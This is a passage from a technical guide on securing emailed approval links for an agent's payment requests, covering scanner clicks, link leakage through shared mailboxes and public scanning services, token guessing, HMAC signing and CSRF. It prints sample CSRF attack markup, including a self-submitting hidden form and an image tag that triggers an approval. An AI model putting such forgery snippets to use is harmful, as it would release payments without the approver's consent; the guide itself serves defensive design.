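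The tutorial's server stores only an HMAC of the token, so someone who stole the database could not use it to make working links. A single database command checks that the token matches, that it hasn't expired and that the subscription is still pending, then records the confirmation and deletes the stored HMAC. If Dana pressed Approve twice quickly, a server built this way would accept only the first press.

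According to the tutorial, an automated program can still submit the form because the token alone authorises the action. If the page also relied on a signed-in session, the form would need protection against cross-site request forgery. The tutorial omits this protection because its subscribers don't sign in.

### Pages that submit themselves

Some developers want the protection of a POST without making people press anything, so they add a script that submits the form as soon as the page opens. In an ordinary browser the action completes by itself, but a scanner that fetches the page without running its scripts doesn't trigger it.

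In June 2019, a developer commented on *Do mail servers follow links in emails* that a self-submitting form had made emailed logins work despite a client's mail scanner. The comment about Microsoft submitting forms appeared in the same thread two years later, so the trick may have stopped working by then. Neither comment included a log to support its claim.

Bert Hubert, founder of the software company PowerDNS, gives stronger evidence in *Shifting Cyber Norms* on berthub.eu. He built a website for following the Dutch parliament that let users sign in with a single-use emailed link. One user could no longer sign in because the site always reported that the link had already been used. The login completed only after a script on the linked page sent a POST request.

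Hubert's server log had three relevant lines. The first was a request from the user. The second was a POST from 40.94.87.80, a Microsoft address, and the server returned 55 bytes. The third was another request from the user, and the server returned 28 bytes, which meant the login had failed. Microsoft's software had opened the page, run its script and sent the POST, which used up the login before the user could log in.

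The Microsoft request also had a fake User-Agent header, so a check that relies on programs to identify themselves could have missed it. A filter that included its address would have caught it. The log supports Hubert's claim about Microsoft, but it comes from one website and doesn't show how often this happens. He says other email scanners do the same, but gives no log for them.

If Dana's confirmation page had a script that pressed Approve when the page loaded, the same scanner could release the $4,800 before she read the email. The server would receive a POST with a valid token, just as it would if she had pressed the button. Suped therefore advises developers not to change anything through scripts that run on page load, even if they use POST.

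Hubert had not seen the scanner press a button, but he thought this was "probably only a matter of time". His undated article was online by 5 February 2025, when it was listed in the show notes for *Build software that lasts!* (2025), Changelog's podcast interview with him. No published log appears to show a scanner pressing a confirmation button since then, and Suped's October 2026 guide still recommends a form that the recipient submits. A scanner that can run scripts could easily press a button too, so this protection depends on security companies choosing not to make their scanners press buttons.

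On an Elixir programming forum, ostap asked whether a short timer could submit a login form automatically. Another developer, garrison, warned that scanners had probably been running scripts for a while, since an attacker could otherwise hide a malicious page behind a script. garrison also claimed that scanner developers had an understanding with web developers never to send POST requests, but Hubert's log shows that Microsoft's scanner sent one, at least when a page's script triggered the request.

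Hubert advised against relying on single-use links and recommended letting a user complete a login or email confirmation again after a scanner has done so. That is reasonable for a login, because the user only wants to get in. It doesn't help Dana, because if a scanner has already approved the payment, letting her approve it again won't bring the money back.

### Auth0's two settings

Auth0's *Magic_link_redeem_on_post flags* describes settings that let the login provider's customers choose between these designs for links that confirm a user's email address. The first, `magic_link_redeem_on_post`, determines whether a GET or a POST completes the confirmation. It is on by default, so the link opens a page with a form and a single button.

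Auth0 also submits this form with a script to save users the extra press. Because some scanners may run scripts, it offers a second setting, `disable_magic_link_auto_form_submission`, which makes users press the button themselves. This setting is off by default. Applied to Dana's payment, the combinations would work as follows:

| Configuration | Scanner that only fetches the page | Scanner that runs scripts | Dana |
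|---|---|---|---|
| GET completes the action | Approves the payment | Approves the payment | Only has to open the link |
| POST, with automatic submission (Auth0's default) | Changes nothing | Can approve the payment | Only has to open the link |
| POST, with automatic submission disabled | Changes nothing | Changes nothing unless it presses the button | Has to press the button |

Auth0's default makes sense for confirming an email address, where a false confirmation usually does little damage. For a payment, the company should choose the configuration in the bottom row, which keeps out scanners that run scripts and requires only one extra press.

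Auth0 has had the same problem with links that unblock accounts. When someone enters too many wrong passwords, Auth0 can block the account and email its owner a link to unblock it. According to Auth0's *Brute-Force Unblock Link in Emails Consumed by Security Scanners*, last updated in July 2024, scanners were activating these links. This removed the block, which was supposed to stay until the owner acted, and the owner then saw an error saying that the URL could be used only once. Auth0 had no workaround at the time.

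Auth0 has since changed the link. It began removing the old behaviour from development accounts on 2 February 2026 and from the remaining accounts on 13 April, according to its *End-of-Life Rollout for the Uncustomizable Brute-force Protection Unblock Email Flow*. A GET request to the new link returns a form instead of unblocking the account. The form submits itself in any browser with JavaScript turned on, and the user can submit it by hand if that fails. This should stop scanners that only fetch pages, but a scanner like the one in Hubert's log could still unblock the account.

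### CAPTCHAs and hidden bot checks

A developer who expects scanners to start pressing buttons might add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The ticket about Jira's false approvals lists this as one possible solution. A CAPTCHA could block a scanner that presses every button it finds but can't solve the puzzle.

Hubert expected CAPTCHAs to annoy users and damage the sender's reputation with Microsoft, though he gave no example of this happening. The damage to reputation is plausible, because a CAPTCHA that hides the whole page stops the scanner from checking it. Putting the puzzle next to the Approve button, with the payment details still visible, would let the scanner inspect most of the page. Dana would still have to solve a puzzle for every invoice, which would show at most that the approver was human.

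After the warning on the Elixir forum, ostap chose a hidden check instead. The page runs a modified copy of BotD, a program that looks for signs of an automated browser, and submits the form automatically only if BotD finds none. If the check mistakes a person for a bot, they can still press the button, which is better than the blank page from n8n's filter. But if the check misses a scanner, the page submits the form automatically. ostap was testing this on a small side project, where a mistake would do much less harm than a false payment.

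### One-click unsubscribe

Scanners also conflicted with one-click links in email marketing, and the internet's standards body produced a formal solution. Hoffman-Andrews (2014) pointed out, in a comment on a draft of the W3C's guidance on capability URLs, that unsubscribe links typically acted on a GET despite the draft's advice. Many marketing emails also carry an unsubscribe address in a hidden header called List-Unsubscribe, so mail services such as Gmail can show their own unsubscribe button.

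*Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (RFC 8058; Levine and Herkula, 2017) reports that anti-spam software often fetched the unsubscribe links in email headers and unsubscribed people by accident. Senders could not automatically tell these fetches from real requests, so they added confirmation pages. The pages stopped the accidents but made unsubscribing harder, and frustrated recipients could report the mail as junk instead. They also prevented mail services from unsubscribing people in the background, because the services' software would have had to interpret each sender's page.

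RFC 8058 solves this with a specific POST request. The sender includes the unsubscribe address in the List-Unsubscribe header and adds a second header, List-Unsubscribe-Post, with the value `List-Unsubscribe=One-Click`. A DKIM signature must cover both headers. When the user chooses to unsubscribe, the mail service sends that value to the address:

```http
POST /unsubscribe/7f3c9a HTTP/1.1
Host: lists.example
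Content-Length: 26
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

A GET to the same address can still open a confirmation page, so an ordinary scanner that fetches it changes nothing. West recommends RFC 8058 for actions that really need one click. The standard prevents accidental unsubscribes by giving real unsubscribe requests a different form from an ordinary fetch. West also claims that well-behaved prefetchers skip the address when they see the header, but the standard contains no such instruction.

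An approval system could copy this request format but would gain very little assurance from it. Levine and Herkula forbid mail services to send the POST without the user's consent, but they don't specify when or how a service obtains that consent, and the sender receives no proof of it. The standard also allows for mail services that automatically unsubscribe closed or abandoned mailboxes, with no user present.

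The request must not include cookies, login details or anything else that links it to the user's earlier activity. This protects the privacy of someone leaving a mailing list, but it removes the information a company would need to show that Dana approved a payment. Levine and Herkula also acknowledge that anyone with access to the message can unsubscribe its recipient. A wrongly unsubscribed reader can usually sign up again, but a company may never recover the $4,800 it paid a fraudulent supplier.

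### Who pressed the button

Requiring a manual button press rules out most of the software that opens approval links, but it doesn't prove who pressed the button. The signed token in West's example includes a user ID, `user_42`, and he describes the token as carrying the user's identity. But the server puts that ID in the link before sending the email, so it identifies only the intended recipient. If Dana's assistant opened the message and pressed Approve, the log would still name Dana.

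West advises developers to record the IP address, user agent and time of each action, in case someone later denies having clicked. These details would do little to distinguish Dana from an assistant who works in the same office and uses the same browser. A button press is good evidence that a person made the decision, but the only thing connecting it to Dana is that the server sent the email to her address.

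## How forwarding and shared mailboxes pass on the power to approve

If Dana forwards the email about the $4,800 payment, the recipient gets the same Approve link, and the approval server can't distinguish clicks on the two copies. Forwarding the email therefore gives the recipient the power to approve the payment as well as the information in it. A confirmation page stops most software from approving the payment through a copy of the link, but a person who opens the link can press the button as easily as Dana can.

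Gravity Flow, a workflow add-on for WordPress, acknowledges this in its documentation. Its approval emails can link to the site's admin area, where approvers must sign in, or to a public page, where a token in the link replaces the sign-in. Gravity Flow warns that these tokens "can be used by anyone with access to the link" and advises approvers not to share or forward the emails. The one-click links also skip any required fields or notes. If Dana's company requires approvers to give a reason for each payment, someone with a forwarded copy could approve this payment without giving a reason.

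Approvers will struggle to follow advice not to forward approval emails, because office email systems copy messages in many ways, some without any action by the approver.

### Copies of the message

People often forward an approval request because they are being careful. Suppose Dana doesn't recognise the supplier, so she forwards the email to the purchasing manager and asks whether the invoice is genuine. The manager might click Approve, thinking this is how to answer her. Or he might write to the supplier to check the invoice number. Most email programs quote earlier messages below a reply or forward, so the supplier could receive a working link that approves its own payment.

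Automatic forwarding rules pass on the power to approve without anyone considering the individual message. If Dana sets up a rule before going on leave, her deputy receives every approval request along with her other mail, even if the company doesn't allow the deputy to approve payments. The copy usually arrives within seconds, long before the link expires.

Many companies also give several people access to one mailbox. An assistant with delegate access can read Dana's mail from the assistant's own account, and a team can open a shared mailbox such as `payments@`. The mail system may record who opened a message, but the approval server doesn't receive that record.

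A distribution list sends a separate copy to each member, and the membership can change without the agent's developer knowing. A list that had three finance managers when the developer set up the approval gate might have twelve members a year later.

Ticketing systems turn incoming emails into tickets that everyone working on the queue can read, and many also email the text to people who follow the ticket. Companies often archive their mail for legal reasons. Tennison adds that administrators may be able to see messages waiting in a mail server's queue, and that recipients may make unencrypted backups that other people later read.

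An intruder who gets into Dana's mailbox can approve the payment without access to the payment system or the agent's platform. If the agent can read the mailbox, the use of a credential sent there does not prove that a human made the decision.

### Who can approve Dana's payment

Suppose a company's policy lets only Dana approve a payment, but the company sends the approval request to `payments@`, a shared mailbox that she and four colleagues can open. A mailbox rule copies the request to Dana's own mailbox, where her assistant has delegate access. The company's ticketing system also imports everything sent to `payments@` as tickets, which eight support staff can read.

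| Location of the message | Who can open it there | People added | Total who can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Dana and four colleagues | 5 | 5 |
| Dana's own mailbox | Dana and her assistant | 1 | 6 |
| Ticketing system | Eight support staff | 8 | 14 |

Fourteen people can approve the payment, and 13 of them have no authority to do so. The total doesn't include the administrators of the mail and ticketing systems, or anyone who receives a forwarded copy. One of the support staff may also have entered the supplier's invoice. To make fraud harder, many companies don't let the same person enter an invoice and approve its payment, but the link would allow it.

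The developer registered Dana as the approver, so the audit log reads "Approved by Dana, 10:52" whichever of the 14 people pressed the button. If the supplier turns out to be fraudulent, Dana could be blamed for a colleague's decision. She could also approve the payment herself and later deny it, and no one could disprove it from the log.

A more accurate entry would be "Approved at 10:52 through the link sent to payments@". This records only information the server has, and an auditor would see from it that the company can't identify who approved the payment.

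### How the URL escapes without the message

Anyone who has the URL can use it to approve the action without having the email. When Dana opens the link, her browser shows it in the address bar and saves it in her history, which may sync to her other devices. Tennison points out that people can copy a URL from the address bar during a presentation or by looking over someone's shoulder. If Dana pastes the link with a stray space in it, the browser may send it to a search engine as a query.

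Servers keep copies of links too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a post about a different kind of data leak, notes that websites commonly record requested URLs in their server logs and analytics. The approval server's log may therefore contain working approval links, which anyone who maintains the server can read.

Click tracking can give the link to another company. Services that send email for businesses often replace each link with one to their own server, which counts the click and then redirects the reader. The service has to keep the original link, so it has a working copy before Dana does. Developers can usually turn tracking off, and should do so for approval messages.

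A confirmation page makes some of these leaks more serious. A single-use link that approves the payment as soon as it opens no longer works by the time it appears in Dana's browser history. With a confirmation page, Dana might open the link, decide to check the invoice first and close the page. The payment is still pending, so the link in her history and in the server's log still works. The confirmation page remains the better design, but its address needs the same protection as a password.

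The page can also reveal its address to other websites. When a browser loads an image from another site, it can send that site the page's address in a header called Referer. If Dana's confirmation page loaded the supplier's logo from the supplier's website, the browser could send the supplier the entire approval link.

Browsers now send less of the address by default. Under W3C's *Referrer Policy*, the supplier's server would receive only `https://approvals.example/`, without the token. A developer can withhold even that by sending the header `Referrer-Policy: no-referrer` with the page, but can also choose a looser policy that sends the full address. W3C also warns that controlling the header doesn't stop capability URLs from leaking in other ways.

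If the confirmation page runs an analytics script from another company, the script can read the page's full address and send it elsewhere, whatever the referrer policy. Some developers put the secret in the fragment, the part of a URL after the `#` sign, because browsers leave the fragment out of the Referer header. As Tennison notes, scripts on the page can still read it, so the confirmation page should load nothing from other companies.

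### Security tools that publish links

Some security tools send the links they find to an outside scanning service, and some of these services publish what they receive. For example, urlscan.io opens a submitted URL in Chrome and saves a screenshot and other details of the page. If the person or program submitting the URL marks the scan as public, anyone can find it through the site's search.

Positive Security's *urlscan data leaks*, published in November 2022, investigated why private links were appearing on urlscan.io. The researchers found password-reset links, invoices and document-signing requests among the site's public scans. They emailed 23 warnings to addresses exposed by these scans, each with a unique test link. Nine of the links soon appeared as public scans, most immediately after the email went out. In a second round, 12 of 24 links appeared as public scans.

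Of the 47 test links, 21 became public. This shows that the leaks were systematic. Software at the affected organisations was probably submitting links from every incoming email. The 45% rate can't be applied to companies in general, because the researchers wrote only to people whose addresses had already leaked in this way.

Most of the public scans seemed to come from automation software that security teams use to process suspicious mail. One employer found that a configuration mistake had leaked an employee's work contract. Another cause was a bug in an add-on for Palo Alto Networks' XSOAR, a widely used product of this kind. The add-on made scans public by default and overrode customers' privacy settings until the developers fixed it in May 2022.

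If Dana's company had this problem and its approval link acted on a GET request, urlscan.io's browser would approve the payment by opening the link. If the link led to a confirmation page instead, the payment would stay on hold, but the working link would appear in a public database, and anyone who found it could open it and press Approve. The screenshot would probably show the supplier's name and the amount.

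### What has changed since 2022

urlscan.io responded quickly to the research. In July 2022 it made its privacy settings easier to find and let companies set a maximum visibility for all their employees' scans. Its post *Scan Visibility Best Practices* (2022) also describes blocklists, rules for deleting sensitive scans and a review of popular add-ons. The post tells customers to check their own submissions for document-signing requests, which work much like approval links.

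Customers can still choose between three levels of visibility. According to urlscan.io's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone can find a public scan, while vetted researchers and companies that pay for access can also find unlisted ones. A private scan doesn't appear in either group's results, but anyone who knows its ID can open it. An approval link in an unlisted scan would therefore be visible to many people outside Dana's company.

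Website owners can ask urlscan.io to block their domain or delete existing scans. A company that runs an approval server should do this, but deletion may come too late. In 2022 urlscan.io was regularly deleting scans of Apple's websites at Apple's request, yet Positive Security still saw new scans appear, each visible for about ten minutes. A request to urlscan.io also has no effect on other scanning services.

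Several of these services were still publishing private links in late 2025. *LEAKYLINKS* examined 20 scanning services and found six that published full URLs from ordinary security work. Over about three weeks in October 2025, Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues collected nearly 2.3 million URLs from those six and used a language model to look for pages that exposed private information. The model flagged 4,417 pages. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and found that 97% did contain private information.

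About a third of those pages concerned email preferences and subscriptions, which may expose little more than an address. The more serious cases included 52 links to a single document-signing service and an online visa page that still showed controls for editing the application. The researchers didn't test the controls, for ethical reasons.

urlscan.io accounted for 1,861 of the flagged pages. It told Mustafa and colleagues that its existing measures couldn't prevent every leak and that it planned to detect sensitive links automatically. Cloudflare's scanning service improved more clearly. After the researchers reported an earlier round of findings, the share of its published URLs that included more than a bare domain name fell from about 20% to 1.7%. The researchers believe their report contributed to the drop.

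Pricing may encourage public scans. According to Cloudflare's *Scan limits*, customers on the free plan get 5,000 public scans a month but no unlisted ones. Theobald (2026), in *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor*, quotes Ali Mustafa as saying that publishing links may be part of the scanning services' business model, since it shows how fast and thorough their scans are.

Strangers do open the published links. Mustafa and colleagues submitted links to decoy pages and recorded 2,710 visits, excluding the first visit to each link, which they assumed came from the scanning service. In 187 visits, the visitor submitted a form, pressed a button or chose an item from a menu. The researchers designed the pages to invite this behaviour, and they couldn't show that any visitor meant harm. The visitors were probably mostly automated, but a confirmation page protects Dana's payment only if no other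 person or program presses the button.

In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) searched about 6.1 million URLs collected in early 2025 from scanning services, web archives and text-sharing sites. Among 12,331 possible leaks, they found 26 password-reset links and 12 active document-signing sessions, in which a stranger could view or change a contract. These are close equivalents of a public approval link, because whoever opens one can act in someone else's name.

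### What the usual limits change

Developers usually protect approval links by signing them, setting an expiry time and limiting each link to one use. They can also send each recipient a separate link. The table shows how each measure, used alone, would affect Dana's payment.

| Measure | Who can approve the $4,800 | What the server learns from a click |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | All 14 people | The link is genuine |
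| Expiry after 24 hours | All 14 people until the deadline, then nobody | Someone used the link in time |
| Single use | Whichever of the 14 people acts first | This is the first decision |
| Separate link sent only to Dana's own mailbox | Dana, her assistant and anyone who gets a copy from them | Someone used the link sent to Dana |

An approval link has to stay valid long enough for Dana to read her email, and anyone else with a copy can use it during that time. Gravity Flow's links last 48 hours by default, so a colleague who reads the shared mailbox that morning has plenty of time to press Approve. An expiry time also does little to protect links that are published automatically. Of the nine test links that became public in Positive Security's first round, most did so immediately after the email went out.

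Even so, a deadline is worth having, because many private links keep working for months or years. Ramadan and colleagues revisited 2,000 of the links they had flagged, and 38% still opened without a sign-in after 75 days. In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied links that companies had texted to phone numbers whose messages anyone can read online. At 177 services, anyone with the link could see a user's personal data, and at 20 of these they could also change the data or use the account. The researchers confirmed 701 working links that exposed personal data, and 46% of them were more than two years old.

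Because the link works only once, only the first decision counts. If one of the support staff presses Approve before Dana has read the email, the server rejects her decision.

Pulse Security's *Sensitive data in URLs* (2026) calls expiry and limited use "fuzzy" solutions because the link itself still authorises access. It suggests letting people open a private link three or more times, since an email scanner might use up a single-use link. A confirmation page makes this unnecessary, because opening the page doesn't use up the link.

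Separate links are the most useful of these measures. Suppose the company allows any of the five people in Dana's team to approve payments and sends each of them a different link. The log can then show whose link someone used. If one link leaks, the company can cancel it without affecting the other four, an advantage Tennison also points out. But the server still can't identify the person who used the link.

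The links must also go to separate mailboxes. If the server sends five personal links to `payments@`, everyone who can open that mailbox can use any of them, and the ticketing system gets copies as well. The log might then name as the approver a colleague who was on holiday when someone else used their link.

Pulse Security describes a stronger option, which is to email a short-lived code when someone opens the link and require it before they can continue. A stranger who found Dana's link on urlscan.io couldn't continue without the code. But the code proves only that the person can read the mailbox at that moment. If it goes to `payments@`, all five people who share that mailbox can enter it, and so can the support staff if the ticketing system imports it.

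A signed link that expires after a day, works once and goes only to Dana's own mailbox is much safer than a permanent link in a shared mailbox. In the example, it would reduce the number of people who could approve from 14 to two, as long as nobody forwarded it, but the server still couldn't tell those two people apart. Danish and colleagues conclude that private links shouldn't be the only proof of identity and that the server should check whether the person is allowed access. Pulse Security recommends requiring a sign-in whenever the recipient already has an account.

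### The case for capability URLs

The same properties make capability URLs useful for other purposes. Tennison gives the example of arranging a meeting between several organisations. The organiser may not know everyone who should attend, so with ordinary accounts they would have to collect names and give each person access. With a capability URL, they can send the link to one contact in each organisation, who forwards it to the right colleagues. Nobody has to create an account for a service they may use only once.

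While the W3C was preparing its guidance in 2014, members of its mailing list disagreed about how far to encourage these links. John Kemp argued that they suited the web's design better than passwords and lists of authorised users, and asked why the W3C seemed so opposed to them. Van Kesteren (2014) replied that they were a great idea but that "unless you're careful, they leak like crazy". He gave the example of a page that loads a common script from Google's servers, which could reveal the page's secret address to Google.

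Noah Mendelsohn thought it was a mistake to encourage capability URLs because the web wasn't designed to keep addresses secret. He worried that browsers, logging software and other programs would eventually have to protect URLs that existing standards let them treat as public. Rees (2014) answered that "the ship has sailed." He argued that people already used secret links because they were less trouble than accounts and passwords, and that telling them to stop would have no effect. He thought it would be more useful to explain the risks and when the links were safe.

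The evidence since then supports both sides. Secret links are still common, as Rees expected, but the studies of scanning services found thousands of them in public, the weakness Mendelsohn described. In its final guidance, the W3C accepts that the links have good uses but warns that for some applications they "will not provide sufficient security".

Capability URLs are reasonable for approvals when a wrong decision does little harm and is easy to reverse. If an agent asks Dana's team which of two rooms to book for a meeting, any of the 14 people could reasonably answer, and the team can change the booking later. Being able to forward the link is useful there because whoever knows the answer can reply. With the $4,800 payment, the company has chosen one person to decide and may not be able to recover the money if someone else approves it. Dana might need a deputy when she is away, but the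 company should choose that person and record the choice, which forwarding a link doesn't do.

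## Forged approvals and cross-site request forgery

The colleagues, support staff and scanners that could approve Dana's payment all had a copy of the link. An outsider without a working link can still try to forge an approval by guessing the link, altering one that the server made for something else, or getting Dana's own browser to send the request (cross-site request forgery, or CSRF). Each attack needs its own defence. For example, signing the link doesn't prevent CSRF, and a CSRF check doesn't protect a link that anyone can guess.

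### Guessing a working link

Suppose Dana's Approve link ended in `/approve/4821`, and the server numbered its requests in order and checked nothing else. Anyone who had seen link 4820 could approve her payment by adding one. An attacker who had never seen a link could try every number up to 10,000. At ten requests a second, this would take less than 17 minutes and would approve all the other pending payments too.

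A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the server cancels the code after ten wrong guesses, the attacker's chance is 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. Without this limit, an attacker making ten guesses a second could try 864,000 codes before a 24-hour deadline, which gives an 86% chance of success. The server also has to count guesses per payment, because if it counted them per code and issued a new code on request, the attacker could get ten more guesses with each new code.

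Even with the limit, the risk grows with the number of pending payments. If 1,000 payments were pending, each with its own code, an attacker who made ten guesses at each would have about a 1% chance of approving at least one.

A 128-bit random token has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker making a billion guesses a second for 24 hours would try 8.64 × 10¹³ of them, which gives a chance of about 1 in 4 × 10²⁴ of guessing the token for a particular payment. If a million payments were pending, the chance of guessing at least one of their tokens would still be only about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸.

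| What the link contains | The attacker's effort | Chance of approving the $4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential number | One request, after seeing the previous link | Almost certain |
| Six-digit code | Ten guesses | 1 in 100,000 |
| 128-bit random token | A billion guesses a second for 24 hours | About 1 in 4 × 10²⁴ |

The last row assumes the server uses a secure random number generator. A token computed from the time and the request number can look just as random, but an attacker who works out the method can compute it too.

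### Altering a link

Sometimes an outsider has a genuine link that should do something harmless. Suppose the company lets suppliers withdraw an invoice, and the supplier of Dana's $4,800 invoice receives this link:

`https://approvals.example/decide?request=4821&decision=reject`

If the server acts on whatever the address contains without verifying it, the supplier can change `reject` to `approve` and release its own payment. Making the request number unguessable wouldn't help, because the supplier already has it.

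A signature prevents this. The server could start with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. But anyone can compute a SHA-256 hash, so the supplier could change the decision and attach the correct new fingerprint. An HMAC adds a secret key that only the server has:

`HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))`

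Here `m` is the text to protect, `K` is the key padded to a fixed length, and `H` is the hash function. The symbol `⊕` combines two strings bit by bit, `‖` joins them end to end, and `ipad` and `opad` are two fixed patterns. The server hashes the text together with one version of the key, then hashes the result together with another version.

The second hash in HMAC prevents an attacker from extending a signed link. If the server computed only `H(K ‖ m)` with SHA-256, an attacker who had one valid link could calculate the correct hash for a longer text without knowing the key. The supplier could add `&decision=approve` to the end of its link, and a server that uses the last value of a repeated field would read it as an approval.

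For the supplier's link, the server would write the request, the decision and the expiry time in a fixed order, so that the text is the same when it creates the link and when it checks the link. If the supplier changed `reject` to `approve`, it would have to guess the new code from 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

The fields need clear boundaries. If the server joined the request number and the amount without a separator, request 12 for $4,800 and request 124 for $800 would both become `124800`, and the same signature would be valid for both. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on web security, avoids this in its sample code by putting each field's length before its value. The code is in OWASP's current CSRF guidance, which Y-Security's *Cross-Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* reproduces.

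OWASP also recommends comparing the code in the request with the recalculated one using a function that takes the same time however many characters match. An ordinary comparison stops at the first difference, so a code whose first character is right takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who could measure this difference reliably could work out a 64-character hexadecimal code one character at a time, in at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 guesses. Each guess would take many measurements over the internet, but using the safer function requires no extra work from the developer.

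According to OSV's *CVE-2026-86077* (2026), n8n accepted a token on a route that should not have released approvals, which shows why a server must bind every token to its purpose. In Dana's case, the signed text could begin with `purpose=approve-payment`. A link the server had signed for viewing an invoice would then fail the check on the approval page, even if it carried the same request number.

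The server must also be able to reproduce the signed text exactly. The n8n server where lorvaill saw every genuine click fail was behind nginx, a proxy that receives web traffic and passes it on. Another user suspected the proxy settings, but changing them didn't help, and the discussion closed before anyone found the cause. If a signature covers the whole address, a proxy that rewrites part of the address can break it. Signing only the fields that determine the decision avoids that problem.

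### How another website can use Dana's session

HTTP treats every request separately, so a website needs a way to recognise Dana after she signs in. It usually sends her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that contains a random session ID. The browser stores the cookie and includes it in later requests to the same website. The approval server then looks up the session ID and finds that it belongs to Dana.

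By tradition, browsers include the cookie whichever page caused the request. Suppose a fraudulent supplier emails Dana a link to a page with "more details" about its invoice, and the page contains this form:

```html
<form action="https://approvals.example/decide" method="post">
  <input type="hidden" name="request" value="4821">
  <input type="hidden" name="decision" value="approve">
</form>
<script>document.forms[0].submit();</script>
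```

Dana is signed in to the approval server in another tab. When she opens the supplier's page, the script submits the form and her browser adds her cookie. The server finds a valid session and a properly formed approval, so it releases the $4,800. The attack works even though the supplier never sees the cookie or the server's reply.

Valsorda (2025), in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, calls this a "confused deputy" attack. The browser is the deputy because the attacker gets it to use Dana's authority on the attacker's behalf. Browsers still allow such requests mainly because blocking them all would break older websites and some systems for signing in to one site through another.

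According to MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, the attack is possible if a website changes something in response to a request, relies only on cookies to check who sent it, and the request contains only values an attacker can predict. Dana's server meets all three conditions if it numbers approval requests in order. The supplier wouldn't need the exact number, because its page could submit forms for 4800 to 4850 in hidden frames.

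CSRF is an old attack, but developers still leave websites open to it. The US non-profit MITRE placed it third in its latest annual ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (December 2025), up from fourth the year before. MITRE linked 1,750 reported vulnerabilities to CSRF, compared with 1,301 for the 2024 list.

CSRF's high place in MITRE's 2025 list of dangerous software weaknesses shows that developers often make the mistake, not that attackers often exploit it. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency's announcement of the list, describes the entries as the weaknesses that adversaries exploit, but the evidence doesn't support that description for CSRF. MITRE ranks weaknesses by the number of reported vulnerabilities and their average severity, and CSRF had no entries in the catalogue of vulnerabilities that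 attackers are known to have used. The catalogue would probably miss an attack on a company's own approval page, though, because it mostly covers software that many organisations use.

### When CSRF matters for approval links

Developers sometimes add CSRF protection to an approval link that needs no sign-in. This adds no security if the link's only credential is a secret token. An attacker who has the token can open the link from their own computer, and an attacker who doesn't have it can't forge a working request for Dana's browser to send, because the request must include the token. As Valsorda explains, CSRF protection is meant to stop other websites from using authority that belongs to the user's browser, not to stop someone who can send any request they like.

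CSRF therefore matters when the server trusts something the browser adds, such as a session cookie or the browser's position inside a company network. The table shows what would happen to Dana's payment without any of the defences described below.

| What the server requires | What the attacker must know | What Dana's browser adds | Can CSRF release the $4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret token, no sign-in | The token | Nothing useful | No. Anyone with the token can approve directly |
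| Sign-in, approves on GET | The request number | Her session cookie | Yes, through a link or an image |
| Sign-in, approves on POST | The request number | Her session cookie | Yes, through a hidden form |
| Sign-in and secret token | The token | Her session cookie | Only if the link has leaked |
| A connection from the office network or the same computer | The request number | Her place on the network | Yes |

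A server that requires sign-in but approves on GET is especially easy to attack. The supplier doesn't need a form or a script. It can put the approval address into a web page as if it were the address of a picture:

```html
<img src="https://approvals.example/decide?request=4821&decision=approve">
```

When Dana's browser tries to load the picture, it sends the approval. The supplier could also email her the address as a link labelled "View invoice". Clicking it would take her to the real approval server and approve the payment. Some servers remember the requested address while a user signs in and send the user there afterwards, so the attack could work even if her session had expired.

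Older versions of Jenkins, a widely used program for building and testing software, had a flaw of this kind. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a GET request from an administrator's browser could create user records. An attacker could use this to fill the system with records, although most disappeared when Jenkins restarted.

Requiring both a sign-in and a secret token is much stronger, but an attacker can still use a leaked link to forge an approval if the server acts on a GET request. Suppose someone finds Dana's link on a public scanning service. They can't approve the payment directly because they can't sign in as Dana, but they can put the link on a web page and get her to visit the page. Her browser then sends the leaked token along with her session, and the server accepts the approval.

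Some internal tools have no sign-in because the developer assumes only employees can reach them. An agent platform running on Dana's own laptop might accept any request that comes from the same machine. The supplier can't connect to either server from outside, but Dana's browser can. If she opens the supplier's page at work, the page can make her browser send a request to the internal server, which accepts it because it came from her laptop.

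### SameSite cookies

A server can limit CSRF by setting the `SameSite` attribute on its session cookie, which controls whether the browser sends the cookie with requests from other sites. The browser sends it if the value is `None` and withholds it if the value is `Strict`. With `Lax`, the browser sends the cookie only if the request loads a new page in the whole tab (top-level navigation) and uses a safe method such as GET.

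`Lax` stops the supplier's hidden POST form, and it stops the fake picture because loading a picture isn't top-level navigation. But it doesn't stop an ordinary link. If Dana's server approves on GET, the supplier's page can send the whole tab to the approval address, and the browser will include her `Lax` cookie. OWASP describes state-changing GET requests as the most common reason SameSite defences fail in practice.

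Moving the approval to POST closes this gap unless the web framework supports "method override", as some do. This feature lets a request sent as GET count as a POST, for example because it contains `_method=POST`. MDN warns that an attacker can use this to get past `Lax`. The browser includes the cookie because the request is a GET, but the server handles it as a POST.

`Strict` would block both attacks, but if Dana followed the link from her webmail to the approval page, her browser would leave out the cookie and the server would treat her as signed out. MDN suggests using `Lax` for the cookie that decides whether to show a page and `Strict` for the one that authorises changes. The `Lax` cookie would let Dana see the payment when she followed the link. When she pressed Approve, the request would come from the approval site, so the browser would include the `Strict` cookie too.

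Developers should set the attribute explicitly because its default is unreliable. OWASP writes that Chrome made `Lax` the default in 2020 and that Firefox and Edge followed, but Valsorda reports that the change mostly failed because it broke too many websites. He says that some browsers use a weaker default that still allows POST, while others have treated new cookies as `None` for their first two minutes. If Dana signs in at 10:50 to deal with a payment, a forged POST at 10:51 could therefore still include her cookie.

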